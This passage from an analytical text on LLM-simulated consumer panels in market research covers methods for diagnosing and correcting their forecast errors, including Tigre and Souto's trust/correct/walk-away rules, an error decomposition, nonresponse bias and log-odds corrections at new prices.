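Adding human answers to simulated ones doesn't always improve a forecast. In *Large Language Models for Market Research*, Wang, Zhang and Zhang (2024) pooled 50 human answers about COVID-19 vaccines with more and more simulated ones. The estimates did not converge on the human values, and with most models they got worse as the simulated answers increased. The researchers then used people's answers to learn how human choices relate to the model's choices and the product's features, and replaced the simulated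 answers with predicted human ones. They report that this reduced the human data needed by 24.9% to 79.8%.

Like van Loon and Kanopka's correction, the method learns the size and pattern of the gap, not its cause.

Tigre and Souto propose diagnosing a synthetic panel's errors before correcting them. They distinguish a panel that represents the wrong customers from one that gives the wrong answers for the right customers. Suppose half of a shop's customers are high earners, of whom 45% buy the coffee, and half are low earners, of whom 35% do. A panel with 80% high earners that predicts purchase rates of 60% for high earners and 50% for low earners would forecast 58% overall, when the true figure is 40%.

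| Part of the error | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong customers | (0.8 − 0.5) × 45 + (0.2 − 0.5) × 35 | 3 |
| Wrong answers | 0.8 × (60 − 45) + 0.2 × (50 − 35) | 15 |

Correcting the two groups' weights removes only the 3 points. Almost every cause in this section's first table falls under the other 15 points, so this division doesn't separate those causes from one another.

Tigre and Souto's rules lead to one of three verdicts.

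| Verdict | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Trust | Profiles that overlap with the real customers, and human answers that rise with the simulated ones at a slope between 0.5 and 1.5 in every group |
| Correct | Human evidence of the same kind, plus a list of everyone invited to the survey, a record of who answered, and good reason to think that people who didn't answer resemble similar people who did |
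| Walk away | A serious failure, such as very little overlap, models that rank the customer groups differently, or human and simulated answers that move in opposite directions |

A researcher can reach the verdict "walk away" without any human answers, but needs them to reach "trust". Each verdict applies only to one kind of question, model version, prompt and population. Tigre and Souto call their numerical limits working defaults and apply them inconsistently. In their worked example, they abandon a customer group with a slope of 0.48 but treat high-income customers with slopes of 0.21 to 0.28 as candidates for correction.

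The rules for trusting a panel limit the slope but not the level, a weakness that matters for missing non-purchases. In the log-odds test, the model that says yes too often overestimates purchases by about 13 percentage points on average, but its slope in purchase shares is about 0.97, well within the limits. An optional check of the overall shares would catch this error. Agreement between models would not reveal it, because models that learned from the same incomplete web text could all be wrong in the same way. Tigre and Souto nevertheless treat agreement as a likely sign of real patterns in the population.

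Human data can still help identify causes when the same model answers several kinds of question. Tigre and Souto examined simulated copies of 2,058 Americans, which GPT-4.1-mini produced from each person's answers to hundreds of earlier questions. In the grocery survey, the copies accepted 43.1% of the offers and the people accepted 44.1%, with slopes between 0.80 and 0.93. On the conjunction fallacy, where people judge a detailed description to be more probable than one part of it, the slopes were only 0.25 to 0.28 because the copies reasoned too logically.

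The people and the model were the same in both tasks, so the difference between the results suggests that the second error came from predicting choices as if people were rational. The grocery result is also evidence against the idea that the model overpredicts yes by a fixed amount, at least when it has a lot of information about each person. But nobody in the grocery survey had to pay, so the copies may still overestimate real purchases.

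The human sample can also have the same gap as the text. If customers who dislike the coffee ignore the shop's survey, correcting the model with the survey answers pulls its forecast towards the views of customers who like the coffee. Tigre and Souto tested a correction that uses the list of invited customers to allow for those who didn't answer. It worked well when the chance of answering depended only on recorded characteristics. When they hid some of the grocery answers depending on what the answers were, the corrected purchase rate was off by an average of 1.8 percentage points, and its 95% confidence interval contained the true rate only 4.2% of the time.

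Even with a complete human sample, a company that applies the correction at a new price needs to know the form of the error. If the model predicts that 55% of people will buy at $6 and 40% do, subtracting 15 percentage points and subtracting 0.6 from the log-odds work equally well. At $10, where the model predicts 20%, the first correction gives 5% and the second gives 12%. The true share is 12% if the model's only error is a constant shift in log-odds. Human answers at a second price would show which correction to use, but not whether the 0.6 came from the training text, post-training or what people say they would buy.
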